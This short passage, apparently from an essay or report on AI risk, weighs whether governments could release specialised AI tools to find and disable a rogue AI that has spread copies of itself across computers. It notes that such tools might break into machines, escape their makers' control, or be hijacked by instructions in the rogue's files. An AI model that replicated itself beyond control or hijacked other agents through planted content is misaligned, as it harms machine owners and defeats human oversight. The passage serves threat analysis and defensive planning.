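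**AI tools that hunt the rogue.** A government could release specialised AI systems to find the copies and disable them. If this worked, it would do much less damage than the other two measures, because the tools could leave other computers alone. But the tools might have to break into machines and spread much as the rogue had done, and their makers could lose control of them too. They would also need hardening against hijacking, because they would have to read files and messages the rogue had written. Tools that deleted the rogue's files or ended its programs could succeed even if the rogue had the same hardening, but tools that relied on giving it instructions probably could not.
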